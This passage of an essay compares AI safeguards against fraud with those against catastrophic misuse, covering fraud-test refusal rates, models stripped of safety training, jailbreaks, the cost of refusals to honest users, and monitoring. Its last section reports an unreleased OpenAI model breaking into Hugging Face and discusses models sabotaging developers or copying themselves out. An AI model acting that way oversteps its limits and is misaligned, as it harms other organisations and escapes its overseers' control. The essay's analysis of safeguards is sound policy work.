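Persuasion is the ability most useful to a romance scammer, and the companies' policies on it are unusually tentative. Fortune (2025) reported in April that OpenAI would deal with manipulation through its terms of service and by monitoring how people used its models. OpenAI's 2026 governance framework covers manipulation again, but describes it mainly in terms of propaganda and election interference, and OpenAI still prefers monitoring to testing before release. Google has what it calls an exploratory threshold for models that can substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour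 in high-stakes situations, which might cover a model that could talk thousands of people out of their savings.

Hacking is part of both problems. The middle tier of OpenAI's three-tier hacking scale covers models that help small organisations carry out more attacks by removing whatever held them back, which is close to what the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates got from Claude. When a model reaches a higher tier, the safeguards OpenAI adds to prevent a disaster can also hinder ordinary thieves. In September 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking and therefore needed stronger safeguards. Romance scammers, however, seldom ask for anything that such safeguards would block.

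OpenAI's loss-of-control category also includes actions an AI takes on its own that would be extortion or theft if a person did them. Extortion therefore breaks the usage rules if a person uses ChatGPT to commit it, but may pose a systemic risk if a model does it on its own.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups criminal use of AI with cyberattacks and biological weapons under "malicious use", and puts loss of control under malfunctions. For choosing safeguards, this grouping makes more sense than one based on the size of the harm, because refusals and account bans work on human users, whatever their aims.

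### What refusals do to fraud

The best evidence that safeguards affect fraud comes from the AI Security Institute's fraud tests. In those tests, 5.6% of all replies contained material ready for immediate use or something stronger. Mai and colleagues found that the figure was 22.5% for two open-weight models that other people had altered to remove their safety training.

The 5.6% includes the altered models, so the real gap is wider. The institute tested about 30 combinations of models and settings, two of which were the altered models. If each combination faced the same questions, the altered models gave about a fifteenth of the replies, and the figure for all the others was about

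$$\frac{5.6 - 22.5/15}{14/15} \approx 4.4\%$$

The altered models gave ready-to-use help about five times as often, but their replies weren't much more informative. Of those replies, 10.7% scored highly for information, compared with 7.5% overall, and an unaltered model from the French company Mistral had the highest average information score when the user gave an innocent purpose. Removing the safeguards mostly made the models more likely to do the work.

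Some of the safety training survived in an odd form. When a user asked one altered model for realistic backstories for dating profiles, it supplied them and then advised the user to "be authentic and honest".

According to the AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, almost all of the few really useful replies came from open-weight models with weakened or missing safeguards. By the arithmetic above, the two altered models can account for only about a quarter of the ready-to-use replies. Unaltered models must have produced the rest, so the safeguards that companies ship also vary a great deal.

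The institute also concludes that safety training, "not capability level", determines the risk of misuse. That is plausible for fraud, because even a weak model can write a friendly message, but it would be wrong for hacking, where an obedient but incompetent model can't break into anything. The comparison also wasn't controlled, because the researchers didn't test each altered model against its own original.

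The forum evidence also suggests that refusals matter. Members complained that jailbreaks soon stopped working, and Hughes and colleagues concluded that safeguards and crowded markets were both having real effects on the growth of new harms. They also discuss Grok, a chatbot built into the social network X, whose image generator was released without most safeguards. In early 2026, people used it to make sexualised and violent pictures of real people without their consent, and the uproar led to calls to ban X. People with some technical skill could already adapt open image models to do this, but Grok made it available to everyone on a popular platform with no setup. Safeguards can therefore prevent a lot of harm even when a determined person can get around them.

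### Models with the safeguards removed

Altered open-weight models are the main reason to doubt that refusals can limit fraud for long. The AI Security Institute describes them as widely available. One of the two it tested was based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. When the user gave an innocent purpose, this altered version averaged 3.26 out of 6 for usable help, the highest score of any model in the study. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much newer and more capable model, scored lowest, at 1.45.

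A fraudster doesn't need a frontier model to draft messages, and no company can ban someone who runs a model on their own computer. But many offenders kept trying to get around the safeguards on mainstream products, evidently because they thought the better model was worth the effort.

Safeguards on the best closed models do more against hacking and weapons than against scam emails. Open models are still some months behind there, but freely available models have been able to write passable scam emails for years.

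The spread of open models also affects what companies are willing to release. When Google decides whether a model is safe enough, it considers what other public models can already do. It reasons that if they are just as capable and have fewer safeguards, releasing one more probably adds little risk. This is often true for fraud, since a scammer who is refused may just use another model. But the same reasoning applied to weapons would let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone.

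OpenAI and Anthropic also take competitors into account. Fortune reported in 2025 that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic used to commit to reducing its own models' risks to an acceptable level, whatever its rivals did. It now separates what it will do alone from the stricter measures it thinks the whole industry should take, and says it can't promise to follow the stricter measures unilaterally. It argues that if careful companies stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

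### An ordinary email

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think it is often a mistake to look for safety inside the model. In their 2024 essay *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*, they point out that a phishing email is just an ordinary email. It might tell an employee that a deadline is close and that they need to open a link, and an honest manager could send the same words. The harmful part is the web page behind the link. The model writing the email isn't given that page, so it could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

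They would put the main defences where the harm becomes visible, such as in email filters and web browsers. The same reasoning applies to other companies a fraudster has to deal with. A bank can see a pensioner sending $50,000 to an account that opened last week, and a phone company can see one number calling thousands of strangers. These defences work even if the fraudster's script came from an altered model on somebody's laptop.

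The institute's results partly support this argument. Stating an innocent purpose for a request raised the average score for usable help by 0.86 points, and the score rose for every model. For identity theft, where the questions were more technical, the average rose from 1.17 to 1.89. The change was smaller for romance scams and CEO impersonation. Mai and colleagues suggest this is because honest and harmful requests are harder to tell apart when the subject is persuasion.

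But a model often has more context than a single email. In one of the institute's tests, a model refused to recommend software for gathering information discreetly, reasoning that the progression of the conversation "strongly indicates malicious intent". In another run with the same question, the same model gave the technical details and only noted that they could be misused. Models can sometimes infer a person's purpose, but not consistently enough for anyone to rely on them alone.

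The AI company can see even more. The Chinese dating-app studio's conversations looked innocent individually, but its millions of messages were easy to notice. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is much stronger against refusals than against monitoring accounts. Monitoring also works better when companies share what they know. For example, a lead from WhatsApp helped OpenAI find a scam network.

Banks can miss scams too, because they usually see only the end, when the victim may have trusted the scammer for months and authorises the payment willingly. Most of the people the FBI contacted during cryptocurrency scams didn't know they were being cheated, so a warning on a banking app may not convince such victims. An AI company that closes a scammer's account in the second week of a scam could protect people the bank would never have suspected of being victims. But if the scammer then switches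 to an altered model, the bank is again the better defence.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require model developers, the services that host models, the businesses that build on them, and users to secure the systems they control. AI companies benefit if others share this responsibility, but the proposal also covers developers, and it would be hard to protect a badly maintained hospital network by regulating AI companies alone.

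### What refusals cost honest users

Refusing an honest request can also do harm. This matters more for fraud than for weapons because many people have good reasons to write persuasive messages.

Suppose people make 10 million requests for such messages in a day, and one in 10,000 comes from a fraudster (all the numbers are invented). A filter catches 90% of the fraudsters' requests and wrongly refuses only 1% of honest ones:

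| | Requests | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters | 1,000 | 900 |
| Honest users | 9,999,000 | 99,990 |

The filter blocks 111 honest requests for every fraudulent one, and many of the fraudsters will just reword theirs. The honest users might include a charity writing an appeal, or a bank preparing a fake phishing email to train its staff. A crude filter could even block someone from asking about a suspicious text message they received.

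Far fewer people have an honest reason to ask how to make a pathogen more dangerous. If only 10,000 such requests arrived in a day, the same 1% error rate would inconvenience about 100 people. A company can deal with them individually, and Anthropic already exempts some trusted users from the filters that block help with biological and chemical weapons. A virologist may be willing to apply for such an exemption, but it would be unreasonable to require a small business to apply for one before writing a sales email.

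Hacking is somewhere in between. Security staff have to look for the same weaknesses as thieves, so refusing everyone's requests for help with hacking would benefit attackers who already have other tools. OpenAI argues that defenders currently have a brief advantage and should get the most advanced AI while that advantage lasts. AI companies then have to decide whom to trust, and a small clinic may find it harder than a large bank to prove that it deserves access.

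### How many failures are tolerable

A safeguard that stops 95% of attempts would be a great success against fraud, and the company could study the failures to improve it. But it would probably let through at least one of 20 people seeking help with a weapon that could kill thousands.

Suppose the company wants less than a 1% chance that any of those 20 people gets the model's help. If $r$ is the chance of stopping each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the company needs

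$$r^{20} \ge 0.99, \quad \text{so} \quad r \ge 0.9995$$

The same kind of filter can be used against both crime and catastrophic misuse, but with very different settings. A filter against catastrophic misuse must fail no more than about once in 2,000 attempts. Reaching that level probably means refusing many more legitimate requests, which a company can justify for a few dangerous subjects but not for everything people might use in a scam.

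The calculation also assumes that each of the 20 people succeeds or fails independently, which is too optimistic. If somebody posts a working jailbreak online, all 20 may get past the safeguards on the same day. For fraud, the harm would be serious but short-lived. Anthropic expects its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons to keep meeting its standard, but says it can't guarantee this when attackers continually adapt.

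Society's ability to recover also affects how strict the safeguards should be. Google considers this when deciding how well to guard its model files, since anyone who stole them could remove the safeguards. It expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage from hacking. It thinks manipulation would do harm more slowly and that society could defend itself against it, whereas defences against some chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats are difficult to build. Yet Google recommends the same level of security for all three risks. For weapons, its reason is that the people who would gain most from the model's help are unlikely to be able to steal it.

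### When the danger is the model

Refusals and account bans can't stop an AI that acts against its own developer. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was unreleased, so there was no customer to refuse or ban. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI wasn't running its new monitoring on that model because it had underestimated the model's abilities.

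OpenAI has since made the monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its most capable models, and also applies it whenever Astra uses tools. The system checks every token (a word or piece of a word) and is designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of anything worrying. It adds about 20% to the computing cost. That would be a lot to spend on catching romance scams, but it may be reasonable for catching a model that is attacking another company.

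Anthropic lists separate measures for models that might sabotage their developers, including limiting what a model can access inside the company, testing whether it could do damage unnoticed, and checking for signs that it tends to deceive people. Google requires a review of its safeguards against misuse only before it releases a model to outsiders, but it reviews the danger of misalignment before some internal uses as well. Ordinary criminals don't normally have access to unreleased models, so these internal checks do little to stop them.

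Some measures serve both purposes. Strong security around model files makes it harder for a thief to steal a model and for the model to copy itself out. Monitoring an agent's actions could catch a network attack whether a customer ordered it or the agent started it on its own. A hospital that fixes old security flaws and can restore its systems quickly is safer from both extortionists and a runaway model. Fewer of the defences against fraud serve both purposes. Delaying suspicious transfers can save a bank's customers a lot of money, but it does almost nothing to prevent extinction.
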